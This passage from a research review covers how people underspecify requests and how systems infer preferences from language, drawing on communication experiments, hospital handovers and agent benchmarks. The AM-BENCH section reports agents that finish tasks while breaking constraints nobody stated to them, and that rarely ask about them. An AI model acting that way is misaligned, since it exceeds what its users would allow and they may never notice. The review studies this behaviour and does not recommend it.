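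In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, Lau and colleagues (2022) tested 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers on 12 similar phrases. The pairs sat back to back and had an incentive to succeed. The speakers also predicted whether an American who knew no Chinese would understand them. The researchers then played the recordings to 120 such Americans. The table compares the results with those of Keysar and Henly.

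| Experiment | Success by guessing | Listeners understood | Speakers' estimate | Listeners' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keysar and Henly, English | 50% | 61% | 72% | – |
| Lau and colleagues, Chinese listeners | 25% | 44% | 70% | 85% |
| Lau and colleagues, American listeners | 25% | 35% | 50% | 65% |

The speakers overestimated the Chinese listeners' success by 26 percentage points and the Americans' by 15. The Americans could make an informed guess, because they read each phrase and its four possible meanings in English and only had to interpret the tone of voice. They did this slightly better than chance. The speakers realised that the Americans would understand less, but they didn't lower their estimates far enough.

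Confidence was a poor guide to which phrases had failed. When speakers thought a Chinese listener had understood, they were right half the time, hardly better than the overall success rate of 44 per cent. Both people believed a phrase had succeeded 61 per cent of the time, and about half of those times both were wrong. These figures come from yes-or-no judgements about each phrase, so they may exaggerate the overestimation in the way described above. Savitsky and colleagues avoided that problem by asking for totals.

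Listeners can be most overconfident when they recognise some of the words. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026) found that Italians overestimated their understanding of a speaker's intentions more in Spanish than in a Chinese dialect. Mandarin speakers showed the reverse pattern. Listeners who heard the more familiar language were more confident, and this accounted for their greater overestimation. A confident listener is unlikely to ask what the speaker meant.

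### What conversation repairs

None of these listeners could ask a question. In ordinary conversation listeners ask, look puzzled or do the wrong thing, and the speaker can then try again. Lau and colleagues accept that their findings apply most directly to messages that allow no reply, such as letters and recorded announcements, and only tentatively to conversation.

Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, measured how much the exchange between speaker and listener contributes to understanding. A director looked at a model made of six to eight large Lego blocks and told a builder, who could not see it, how to make a copy. Each pair copied ten models. In 14 pairs, the director could watch the builder's hands and blocks. In another 14, a barrier blocked the director's view of them, but the two could still talk. Ten more directors recorded their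 instructions for a builder to hear a week later.

Pairs took about a minute and a half per model when the director could watch, and about three minutes when a barrier was in the way. They made few mistakes, getting five of 140 models wrong in the first case and seven of 140 in the second. Builders who had only a recording took about four minutes, although they could pause and rewind it, and they got 39 per cent of the models wrong. They chose or placed 12.5 per cent of the blocks wrongly, compared with 0.8 per cent for the pairs who talked across a barrier. The most accurate pair with a recording did only as well as the least accurate pair with a barrier.

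The instructions were largely at fault. One builder got all ten models wrong, and when the researchers gave the same recording to a second builder, he got nine wrong. The directors could study each model for as long as they liked before speaking, and they knew the builder would have only the recording. They took about four and a half minutes over each set of instructions and still left out information the builder needed. They were at a disadvantage partly because they never learned about their mistakes, whereas the experimenter showed the pairs who worked together any errors after each model. But one-way messages typically lack such correction too.

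In the videos of the other pairs, builders held up a block or kept it just above where it seemed to belong, and the director confirmed the choice or changed the instruction mid-sentence. When the director could not see this, builders described what they had done and asked whether it was right. Checking then took 21 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent when the director could see the work. Seeing the work therefore saved a great deal of time, but talking was enough to keep errors rare. This suggests that an exchange of written messages could also prevent most errors, if the two people ask about the right things.

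People can repair a misunderstanding only if somebody notices it. A director could compare the builder's model, or the builder's description of it, with the one on the table. Someone expressing a wish often has nothing to check until the listener acts. Keysar recalls being in a Jerusalem bookshop with his wife, who didn't know Hebrew, just before a Passover meal with his family. She pointed to copies of the text used at the meal and asked whether it would all be in Hebrew. "Of course," he said, and went on looking. She had meant that they should buy a copy in English, and thought this so obvious that his answer seemed rude. He took two days to work out what had gone wrong.

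A listener who asks a question can also misunderstand the answer. Lau and colleagues describe a Mr Bassok, whose travel agent asked for his first initial. He said "Y", and she explained that she needed it for the reservation. He realised that she had heard "why", so he told her that Y was his initial and spelled out his surname. She took the last two letters to mean "OK" and sent him a ticket for Y. Bass. He noticed the first misunderstanding because her reply made no sense, but nothing in the conversation revealed the second.

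The argument that feedback corrects misunderstandings in conversation is therefore strong when people can see or hear what the listener is about to do, but it offers little reassurance about a single message that somebody reads without answering. Clark and Krych point out that journalists and novelists manage without immediate feedback, but they have learned through training and practice to revise for readers who can't ask questions. Most people who write a request have not learned to do this.

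A listener who can reply will learn more by showing the speaker a proposed choice than by asking whether the message was complete. If Ben sends Ana a photograph of the carton in his hand, she can see that it is cow's milk. If he asks whether "milk" is all he needs to know, she will probably say yes. A system that learns from stored messages can do neither, so its speaker model must allow for people who left out something important and believed they had made it clear.

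## Records of what people leave out in real exchanges

Speakers in the laboratory were too confident of being understood, but the researchers had deliberately given them ambiguous sentences. Doctors handing over patients at the end of a shift choose their own words, can answer questions and know that a mistake could harm someone, yet they too overestimate how much they communicate.

### Handovers between hospital shifts

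Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010), in *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, studied first-year doctors at a children's hospital in Chicago. The conditions were good, according to UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010). Doctors finishing a night shift spent 10 to 15 minutes briefing their replacements in a room set aside for this, with more experienced doctors supervising. The researchers then asked the outgoing doctor to predict what the incoming doctor would list as the important information about each patient, and asked the incoming doctor for the actual list.

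The 52 interviews covered 72 patients. The outgoing doctor failed to convey the most important item about a patient 60 per cent of the time, despite believing that they had conveyed it. The two doctors also disagreed about the reasons behind 60 per cent of the items, such as why a patient was taking a particular drug. Both still rated their handovers highly.

The 60 per cent figure measures how often the incoming doctor failed to learn what the outgoing doctor considered most important. Outgoing doctors may have left that item out less often than this, because an incoming doctor could have heard it and thought something else mattered more. Forgetting is a less likely explanation, since the doctors had the written handover notes with them during the interviews. Similarly, someone who asks for a quiet hotel near the station may care far more about the quiet than the station, but the listener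 can't tell that from the request.

Incoming doctors picked up instructions better than facts. They picked up 65 per cent of their tasks and 69 per cent of the advice about what might happen next, but only 38 per cent of the facts about the patient. A listener who hears a fact still has to work out what to do about it. Ben has to infer more if Ana tells him that a friend is coming to stay than if she asks for oat milk.

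In *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents*, chief residents watched 38 handovers on children's wards and recorded what doctors left out. The doctors omitted a care task in four handovers and a plan for possible complications in 12. These rates are per handover, so we can't compare them with the 60 per cent in Chicago. The doctors were also following a standard order of topics designed to prevent omissions.

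Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024), in *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, measured surplus detail as well as omissions. They had 30 doctors in Geneva work part of a simulated night shift and then hand over the patients to a colleague. Three senior doctors had agreed on what each handover should include. On average, participants passed on 52 per cent of this essential information, and only 37 per cent of what they said was essential. A typical doctor therefore mentioned about five of every ten essential items and added about nine that the senior doctors considered unnecessary.

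Longer handovers tended to be more complete, but doctors with six more years of experience did no better than their juniors. Another panel of experts might have drawn up a different list. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat overspecification and underspecification as opposite ends of one scale. A listener who hears a lot of detail may assume the speaker has covered everything important, when the speaker has left out half of it.

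Some omissions come from familiarity. In *Patient handoff from the perspective of nursing teams in hemodialysis units*, dialysis staff say they have cared for the same patients for so long that they see no need to pass everything on, especially details that identify the patient. They also forget things when a shift is busy. One recalled a technician who started a shift without hearing that a patient was having dialysis without heparin, a drug that prevents clotting.

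### How often listeners ask for more

A listener who lacks information can ask for it. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, counted how often this happens in informal conversation between friends and relatives. They recorded conversations in 12 languages from eight language families, including a sign language. In 48.5 hours they found 2,053 cases where a listener signalled a problem for the speaker to fix, or one every 1.4 minutes.

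Listeners mostly used a general signal such as "Huh?", a question about one part of the message such as "Who?", or a guess for the speaker to confirm, such as "She had a boy?" They tended to choose the most specific one they could. General signals were much more common when there was noise, people talked over each other, or the listener was doing something else. Many of the 2,053 cases were therefore problems with hearing or attention, so the count is not a rate of missing information. The count also leaves out misunderstandings that nobody noticed, as in the Chicago handovers.

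In these repairs, the listener's question and the speaker's answer together were, on average, about as long as the utterance they repaired. This gives speakers a good reason to start with a short message and add detail only if the listener asks. How much Grice's first rule requires speakers to say therefore depends partly on whether the listener can reply. A system that learns only from people's opening messages would miss the details they supplied a moment later and underestimate how informative they were.

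### Requests that people had to revise

AI research agents search for documents over many steps and write a long report with citations, often before the user has any chance to clarify the question. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, asked three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science, to put questions from their own work to one such agent for two weeks. If an answer fell short of their expectations, the junior researchers revised the question and resubmitted it until they were satisfied.

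Wen and colleagues compared the first and last versions of 203 questions and found that 176 of the final versions contained information missing from the first. They sorted the additions into three types. Of the 176 first versions, 45 per cent lacked scope, such as a time period or place, 37 per cent lacked precise terminology, and 33 per cent lacked preferences about the answer, such as criteria for a comparison or a format. Some lacked more than one of these.

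The researchers shared only questions that had failed the first time, so 176 out of 203, or 87 per cent, is not the rate at which people ask incomplete questions. The data also come from just three people, whose individual habits could account for much of the pattern. They are better evidence of what people add after a disappointing answer, and preferences were a substantial part of that.

Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, started from 86,052 questions that people posted with images on Korean websites. They kept 653, after removing most of those that AI models could already answer well, so this collection can't provide a base rate either. One person asked how to remove "this" and attached a photograph of a metal fitting left behind by a ceiling hook. For each question, a model wrote a version that put the missing context into words, and people checked it.

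GPT-5, one of the two best models tested, scored 48 per cent on the original questions and 58 per cent on the explicit versions. The much smaller GPT-5 Nano improved from 21 to 43 per cent. Letting GPT-5 search the web helped slightly less than rewriting the question. In a pilot study with 100 English questions, rewriting raised scores by only 3 to 7 points.

Many of the questions that Choi and colleagues call underspecified may have been clear enough for the people they were addressed to. The photograph already showed the fitting. Another asker wanted to know whether there were more baby dragons besides the three in the picture, and the explicit version added the name of the game and the quest. Other players might well have recognised both. The researchers also favoured questions that had attracted a lot of attention or had an answer the asker had accepted. The gains from rewriting therefore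 come partly from supplying what the askers left out, and partly from making up for the models' gaps in image recognition and background knowledge. An asker can give forum readers as much information as they need, as Grice's first rule requires, and still give too little to a system that lacks their common ground.

### Omissions that researchers made on purpose

Researchers usually measure the effect of an omission by removing a detail from a complete request. This lets them compare the same task with and without the detail, but it can't show how often people leave it out.

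Wen and colleagues used a language model to remove or blur one type of information, or all three, in questions from three test sets, and checked the results by hand. Another model was right only 54 to 58 per cent of the time when distinguishing rewrites of this kind from the real users' first attempts. Three research agents answered both the complete and the incomplete questions, and a model scored every answer against the needs expressed in the complete question. The table gives the average score of the three agents. Not every question contained all three types of information, so the columns cover somewhat different questions.

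| Test questions | Complete | Without preferences | Without scope | Without precise terms | Without all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

In one example, the complete question was about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of tonsils, the agent wrote mostly about patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The agents' citations supported their claims about as often for incomplete questions as for complete ones, so a user who checked every reference might not notice that the report answered a different question.

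Leaving out preferences lowered scores the least, and Wen and colleagues advise users to concentrate on scope and terminology. But the scoring may have missed much of the effect. DeepResearch Bench uses general criteria and a reference answer, so leaving out a wish for a particular kind of comparison might barely affect the score. The other two collections have criteria written for each question, but a missing preference lowers the score only if one of those criteria covers it. ResearchQA's questions and criteria come from survey articles, which are a better guide to what a good answer should contain than to what one reader wants from it.

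Removing preferences caused the largest average drop on ResearchQA, from 0.75 to 0.65, but only 27 questions there contained any preferences to remove. With so few questions, a substantial loss could fail to reach statistical significance, as it did for one of the three agents. Some of the losses may really be small, because a long report often includes a comparison whether or not the user requested one. But no user judged these answers. In the two weeks of logs, where real users did judge the answers, they added a preference in a third of the revised questions that contained new information, evidently because they thought it was worth stating.

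In these tests, "preference" also refers only to the format, depth and criteria of a report, whereas a reward function covers what a person wants from the world, such as a hotel that is quiet at night. We can therefore infer little from the small effect in these tests about how much it matters when someone leaves out a preference about the world.

When preferences were missing, the agents showed no sign of noticing in 62 to 96 per cent of runs, depending on the agent and the collection, and they asked the user for clarification in about 2 per cent at most. Even when all three types of information were missing, only GPT-5.4 asked with any regularity, in 13 to 18 per cent of runs. This is partly understandable for preferences, because a question that leaves one out looks the same as a question from somebody who has none, whereas a missing time period or technical term can make a question look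 vague.

Missing information can do more damage when an agent acts instead of writing a report. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio. It made some instructions ambiguous or incomplete about either the goal (the result the user wants), the context (what the agent needs to know to produce it) or the constraints (rules about what the agent may do along the way). Five models ran every version in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. The table shows the percentage of runs that finished the task and the percentage that obeyed all the original constraints, including any the agent had not seen.

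| Instructions | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

An agent that was not told the goal usually failed to finish, which a user would notice. An agent that was not told the constraints finished as often as one with full instructions but broke the rules nearly every time, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would have missed the problem. Compliance fell by 94 points when the constraints were missing, and by 73 points on average across the missing and ambiguous versions.

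The size of the drop reflects the design of the tasks. Huang and colleagues gave the agents restricted tools that they could use to break unstated rules, and marked them down when they did. In ordinary work, many unstated rules never come into play. But the pattern is plausible outside the test. Someone who asks an assistant to book a flight may not think to add that it shouldn't use their employer's card, and the booking will go through either way. If the system treats a lack of complaints as approval, it may also infer that the user doesn't mind which card it uses.

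Agents that asked a question got no reply, so the researchers estimated what compliance would have been if every question had been answered with the complete instructions. When the instructions left out constraints, compliance would have risen only from 4.7 to 9.4 per cent, because the agents seldom asked. They could finish the task without knowing the missing constraints, so they had little reason to ask.

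Developers who build products on language models face a similar problem, because one set of instructions has to work for many users. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three products, one that explains code, one that gives travel advice and one that describes goods for sale. They wrote instructions that each stated half of a product's requirements, and tested whether models met the other half. Leaving out a requirement reduced how often models met it by 22.6 per cent on average. Models still met 41 per cent of the unstated requirements almost perfectly.

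The unstated requirements that the models met were mostly things nearly everybody wants. They satisfied 71 per cent of those about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 23 per cent of those that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning travellers about the weather. Defaults only cover common preferences, so people with unusual ones lose the most by leaving them unstated. The defaults also changed between model versions. After an update, models were almost twice as likely to get much worse at an unstated requirement as at a stated one.

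Some of the requirements in this study came from instructions that developers had actually written, and models met 65 per cent of these without being told. Developers, like the doctors in Geneva, seem to state what the listener would have done anyway while leaving out things that matter. Stating everything doesn't fully solve the problem, because models followed the stated requirements less well as the list grew. Grice's rule against saying too much therefore had a practical justification for the models tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025, though newer ones may handle long lists better.

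### Preferences that users have not formed

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that users often could not have provided the missing information, whereas all these studies treat it as something the user could have provided. Their example is someone who asks a shopping agent for hiking boots and gives a size, a price and a colour, but has never heard of lug depth. This is the depth of the tread on the sole, and it affects where it is safe to walk. The agent can't learn the user's preference about lug depth by asking, because the user doesn't have one yet.

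Saracay and colleagues divide the features of a product by what a shopper needs to form a preference. Most people can state their price limit as soon as somebody asks. They may need examples before they know which neckline they like, and an explanation before they can choose between fabrics such as viscose and lyocell. The researchers tested this by asking 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Participants could answer directly or ask for examples or an explanation first.

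None of the 25 participants answered every question directly. Those who asked for examples then stated a preference 85 per cent of the time, and those who asked for an explanation did so 75 per cent of the time. This shows that questions alone are often not enough to elicit a preference. It is weaker evidence that people had no preference beforehand, because someone with a vague liking might still look at examples if offered them. The participants were also not actually buying a sweater, so some may have answered just to complete the task.

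The researchers also built a test called CoShop, in which an agent talks with a simulated shopper for up to five turns and recommends five items, and the shopper picks one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94 per cent of the time when it received all the preferences at the start, but after a conversation the shopper picked that item only 28 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2's success rate was 57 per cent when shoppers could answer any question and 28 per cent when they needed examples or explanations for some features. The agents asked many questions and showed examples but didn't explain technical features, so the simulated shoppers never formed the preferences that depended on an explanation.

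CoShop simplifies the idea it is meant to test by giving each simulated shopper a target item, taken from a real person's past purchases or ratings, whose features determine every preference the shopper can form. The preferences therefore exist from the start, and the shopper only becomes aware of them. If people construct preferences as they learn, two agents that showed the same hiker different boots could lead the hiker to want different things. Neither would be what the hiker had wanted all along, so there would be no right answer to score the agents against.

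On either view, a hiker who has never heard of lug depth doesn't break Grice's first rule by leaving it out, because that rule concerns information the speaker has. Grice's speaker who said only "Somewhere in the South of France" could not have named the town without guessing, which the maxims of Quality forbid. A hiker who picked a lug depth at random would be guessing too. But a hiker who realizes they know little about boots and doesn't say so is less informative than they should be.

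Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026), in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, describe a different situation, where users know the missing detail but don't realise that it matters. A patient who asks for a suitable medicine knows about their own allergy, and a guideline could remind them to mention it. The patient has underspecified in Grice's sense, but unintentionally. Task-specific guidelines improved the answers considerably, but the researchers tested them with a language model that wrote the requests and could see the correct answer. The test therefore assumes that users have the missing knowledge.

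A listener should treat an unstated preference differently from one that hasn't been formed. Ben can recover Ana's preference for oat milk by allowing for the chance that she left it out, or by asking her. Neither works for lug depth, because the hiker has not formed a preference about it. If the agent concludes that the hiker is indifferent, that conclusion may seem right until the hiker has to walk down a muddy slope. The agent would do better to keep the question open and explain what the tread is for.

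Stored requests seldom show which of these situations a user was in. The three junior researchers in the study by Wen and colleagues had read at least one full report before they revised a question. They may have had some of the added preferences before reading, and others may have come from the report. Wen and colleagues could have distinguished the two by asking about format and criteria before showing the first answer, when participants could state only the preferences they already had.

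## Tests of preference inference on human utterances

A stored request rarely comes with a record of what the person wanted, so researchers can't use it alone to check an inferred preference. In most tests, they avoid this problem by giving each participant a reward function to communicate, which they then compare with the one a system infers. But speakers with assigned preferences know exactly what they are meant to want, which removes some of the reasons people leave things out.

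### A speaker who plans for later choices

In Sumers and colleagues' mushroom task, a guide advises a tourist who will pick one mushroom from each of *H* patches, where *H* is called the horizon. The guide sees only the first patch. An instruction names a mushroom to take, so it helps in a later patch only if the same kind grows there. A description gives the value of one feature and can apply to many kinds.

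The guide's utility for an utterance *u*, given the feature weights *w* and the visible patch *s*, combines the two benefits:

$$U(u \mid w,s,H) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}}(u \mid w,s) + \left(1-\frac{1}{H}\right)U_{\text{future}}(u \mid w)$$

The first term is the reward the tourist can expect in the visible patch after hearing *u*. The second is the average reward across all the patches the tourist might visit. As in the basic Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, the speaker favours utterances with higher utility.

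In this task, green is worth +2, blue −2, spots +1 and stripes −1, while red and solid are worth 0. Suppose the visible patch holds a spotted red mushroom (+1), a striped red one (−1) and a solid blue one (−2). The table gives the utility of four possible messages to a tourist who takes them literally and usually picks the mushroom that seems best.

| Message | One patch | Two patches | Four patches |
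|---|---|---|---|
| Take the spotted red mushroom | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Spots are worth +1 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Spots are worth +2 (false) | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Green is worth +2 | −0.67 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

Of the true messages, the instruction is best for one patch, stating the value of spots is best for two patches, and stating the value of green is best for four, even though this patch has no green mushrooms. The false message about spots always works better than the true one because its larger number makes the tourist choose more decisively.

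In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) had already found this incentive to exaggerate in simulations of a similar game with coloured shapes. They compared three speakers with different aims. In the table, $\pi_L$ is the probability that the listener chooses an object, $a^*$ is the best object, and *R* is an object's reward.

| Speaker's aim | Utility | True messages | Reward with the visible objects | Average reward with any objects |
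|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | $\ln P_L(w \mid u)$ | 100% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| The best choice | $\ln \pi_L(a^* \mid u)$ | 33% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| A high reward | $\sum_a \pi_L(a \mid u)\,R(a,w)$ | 36% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

The two simulated speakers that aimed to influence the listener's actions did well with the three objects in view but misled the listener about others. When they planned for all nine possible objects instead, the reward-directed speaker's utterances were true 53 per cent of the time, and the average reward rose to 0.95. In an ordinary reference game, all three speakers choose the same words, because the listener picks whichever object they believe is the target. Reference games therefore can't show which aim real speakers have, and neither can these simulations, which included no human speakers.

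### The mushroom experiment

In the 2022 study, Sumers and colleagues put people in the guide's role. They recruited 119 participants online and kept the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each participant advised 28 tourists who would visit one, two or four patches, which produced 2,772 utterances. Participants mostly gave instructions to tourists who would visit one patch and descriptions to the others, as the model predicts.

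A system that learns from such advice may not know how far ahead the guide was thinking. The researchers' listener infers the horizon and the weights together:

$$P_{L_1}(w \mid s,u) \propto \sum_H P_{S_1}(u \mid w,s,H)\,P(H)\,P(w)$$

For each possible horizon, the listener calculates how likely a guide with those weights would be to choose this message, then adds up the probabilities. An instruction suggests that the guide was thinking mainly about the visible patch, so the listener draws cautious conclusions about other mushrooms. A description suggests a longer horizon and supports broader conclusions.

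The table compares this listener with others given the same human advice. The last column shows how much reward each lost over 25 further choices while also learning from experience.

| Listener | Average reward across all patches | Reward lost over 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Always assumes one patch | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Always assumes four patches | 0.91 | 9.67 |
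| Knows the horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The listener that infers the horizon may have done better than the one given the true horizon because it can allow for participants who didn't follow the model perfectly. Some may have thought only about the visible patch even when the tourist had three more to visit. The advantage is only 0.01, however, and the listener given the true horizon lost less reward in the longer test. Both beat the literal listener by much more. Even the listeners with a fixed assumption beat the literal one, although Milli and Dragan had argued that literal interpretation is safer when a person may not be trying to teach.

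A listener who knew every weight and always chose the best mushroom would average 1.75, so the best listener here earned a little over half of that maximum. One message can convey only limited information. If every guide had said that green is worth +2, a literal listener would have averaged about 1.28, but guides often had good reason to talk about the patch in front of them instead.

Pragmatic interpretation raised the average reward by 0.42 for the 1,203 instructions but lowered it by 0.07 for the 1,569 descriptions. The literal listener did poorly on instructions because it chose at random whenever the named mushroom was missing, which happens in two thirds of patches. The pragmatic listener could infer which features had made that mushroom worth recommending.

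The loss on descriptions probably reflects a mistake in the speaker model. The model's guide exaggerates, so a listener who hears that spots are worth +1 still considers it quite possible that they are worth +2. Participants almost always gave the true value, even when an exaggeration would have earned the tourist more, which fits the literal listener's assumptions better. The experiment may have encouraged honesty, since the attention checks required participants to give a feature's true value in at least seven of eight rounds. But those checks offered only +1 and −1, so they didn't penalise exaggeration directly.

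*Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reports two further experiments on the trade-off, which found that people give weight to both truth and usefulness. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits* lists the fitted weights on usefulness, from 0 (only truth counts) to 1 (only usefulness counts). Without steering, the weight was 0.55 when participants chose from 30 messages and 0.75 when they decided whether to endorse a given message. Steering participants towards truth lowered these weights to 0.35 and 0.15 respectively, and steering them towards usefulness raised them to 0.85 and 0.90. A system that assumed one fixed balance would therefore misjudge some speakers, even within the same game.

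### What the menus left out

Participants in the 2022 experiment chose every message from drop-down menus that offered nine instructions and 16 descriptions. They had passed a quiz on the features' values and could open a list of those values at any time. Nobody could forget a feature or fail to realise that it mattered, as a patient might with an allergy.

The menus also prevented most other departures from Grice's maxim. Each description named one feature and gave it a number, so it could not be vague or ambiguous. Participants had no way to add a redundant detail, and the utility equation does not penalize extra words. An egocentric speaker would have had little opportunity to make mistakes, because guide and tourist saw the same patch and the guide's only private information was the list of values they had to communicate.

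Silence about a feature meant less in this task than it does in a real request, because the menu let participants describe only one feature at a time. A participant who gave the value of green had to leave out the other five. The model's listener nevertheless infers from this message that spots, stripes and solid colouring are unlikely to be worth as much as +2 or −2. This is reasonable if guides pick the most useful fact, but the researchers did not score this inference separately, so the results don't show whether it helped. Participants also couldn't say that a feature made no difference, because the researchers had shortened the menu by removing red, solid and the value 0.

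The score of 0.94 therefore comes from an easy case, in which speakers knew the answer and the menu kept their messages clear. The experiment is good evidence that people adapt the kind of advice they give to what the listener will need later, but much weaker evidence about what a listener can infer from an ordinary sentence.

### Requests and feedback in people's own words

In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) let people type whatever they liked. They paired online workers as a customer and a booking assistant. The customer received random preference weights for eight features of a flight, such as its airline, price and number of stops, and described the best of three flights that both could see. They played up to six rounds, with new flights but the same weights. The assistant could guess or ask for another description, and the pair earned more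 when the assistant guessed correctly without asking. Customers therefore had a reason to reveal general preferences as well as identify a flight.

The 2,568 messages ranged from "i like the flight that is $64", which is useful only for that choice, to detailed accounts of which airlines to avoid. The speaker model allows for both kinds:

$$P(u \mid \theta,\text{flights}) = \lambda\,P_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta,\text{flights}) + (1-\lambda)\,P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta)$$

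Here θ stands for the customer's weights. The first term treats the words as a way to pick out the best flight, and the second treats them as a statement of preferences. Lin and colleagues weighted the two terms equally. They estimated the second term from messages in other games, so it reflected how people in this task talked, including what they often left out. They also tried adding pragmatic reasoning to the second term and found no improvement.

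The system then chose the best flight from new sets of three. It was right 59.1 per cent of the time, compared with 52.8 per cent using the first term alone and 57.8 per cent using the second alone. Guessing would give 33 per cent. A system that knew three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the other five would score 60.2 per cent, so the messages were slightly less useful than that knowledge.

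Customers tended to mention their strongest preferences and repeat them in later rounds, so additional messages revealed little about milder preferences. Each flight they asked for, by contrast, gave some evidence about every feature. Lin and colleagues also point out that someone who asks for "the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue, or may only be using the name to identify a cheap flight. The same ambiguity arises in experiments on redundant colour words.

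These results probably overstate how well the system performs, because the researchers tested it on the 91 highest-scoring games, where customer and assistant had understood each other best. Games in which the customer left out something important, or wrongly thought they had been clear, would often have been among the other 722.

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, included people who communicated badly. A teacher watched a learner steer a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points. The teacher could then send any chat message. The researchers recorded 104 human pairs and kept irrelevant and frustrated messages. Teachers praised or criticised the learner's last attempt in 63 per cent of rounds, described the shapes' values in 34 per cent, and said where the learner should have gone in only 6 per cent.

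Another 148 people then taught one of three artificial learners. The literal learner used only the feeling a message expressed and the features it concerned. The pragmatic learner added two rules based loosely on Grice. It counted a bare phrase such as "pink circles" as praise, and after every message it lowered its estimate of each unmentioned feature. The literal learner earned 34.7 per cent of the possible points and the pragmatic learner earned 42.8 per cent. Human learners earned 44.3 per cent, helped somewhat by seeing their scores.

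The pragmatic learner used both rules, so we can't tell from its advantage how much the penalty for unmentioned features contributed. That penalty probably suited this game because teachers seldom described bad shapes, which made a shape they never mentioned more likely to be bad. In other settings, the same rule could produce serious errors. For example, if a traveller never mentions quiet because every hotel so far has been quiet, the learner would infer that the traveller dislikes it.

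The third learner, a neural network trained on the human pairs, earned 35.0 per cent, no better than the literal one. It improved the most when the researchers drew messages from many teachers instead of one, which suggests it handled individual teachers' styles poorly. People differ just as much in how often they name colours.

### Instructions that leave out part of a plan

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, made incomplete requests part of the speaker model. Their system, CLIPS, assumes that a person has worked out a joint plan for themselves and an assistant but mentions only some of it. The model's speaker picks a random selection of the important steps, and a language model puts them into words. The assistant then reasons backwards from what the person says and does:

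$$P(\text{goal, plan} \mid \text{actions, words}) \propto P(\text{goal, plan})\,P(\text{actions} \mid \text{plan})\,P(\text{words} \mid \text{plan})$$

Because this speaker leaves steps out at random, the assistant doesn't take silence about a step as a strong sign that the person doesn't need it. In one puzzle, the person asks for a red key but needs two red keys to reach the red gem. CLIPS fetches both, while an assistant that follows the instruction literally does not.

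In 30 puzzles with four possible gems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 using only the words and 0.31 using only the person's actions. In 25 household tasks with 6 to 12 possible goals, the corresponding figures were 0.63, 0.37 and 0.25. The words were much more informative when the system also had the person's actions, much as Ben could interpret "milk" more easily if he saw Ana looking up recipes that use oat milk.

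The study's 100 participants only judged the puzzles. They gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67, and their judgements correlated closely with those of CLIPS. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote the instructions themselves, inspired by communication they had seen in exploratory studies. The results therefore show that CLIPS can handle the kinds of omission its designers expected, but they do not show how often real requests contain other kinds.

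CLIPS could also work out the missing steps from the rules of the game, since nobody can open two red doors with one red key. Ben has no rule like that from which to infer that Ana's visitor can't drink cow's milk. People also sometimes leave something out of a request because they intend to get it themselves. *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication* (2025) allows for this in its speaker model, where the person who knows the target either walks to it or signals to a partner, whichever takes less effort.

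### Language models as the speaker model

A language model can assign a probability to any sentence, so a system that uses one doesn't need a fixed list of possible utterances. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) uses a language model to estimate how likely a person with each possible goal would be to say what the user just said. For example, someone who wants a cake is more likely to say "I want cocoa" than "I want noodles". The language model works as a speaker model only if its probabilities resemble those of real speakers.

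*Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (2025) used language models to fill in parts of an RSA model and compared the resulting interpretations with people's. The match was better when the language model supplied only the prior expectations than when it also supplied the probability of each utterance, which suggests that the utterance probabilities were the weaker component. Both versions matched people better than asking the language model directly what the speaker meant, so the RSA structure was useful.

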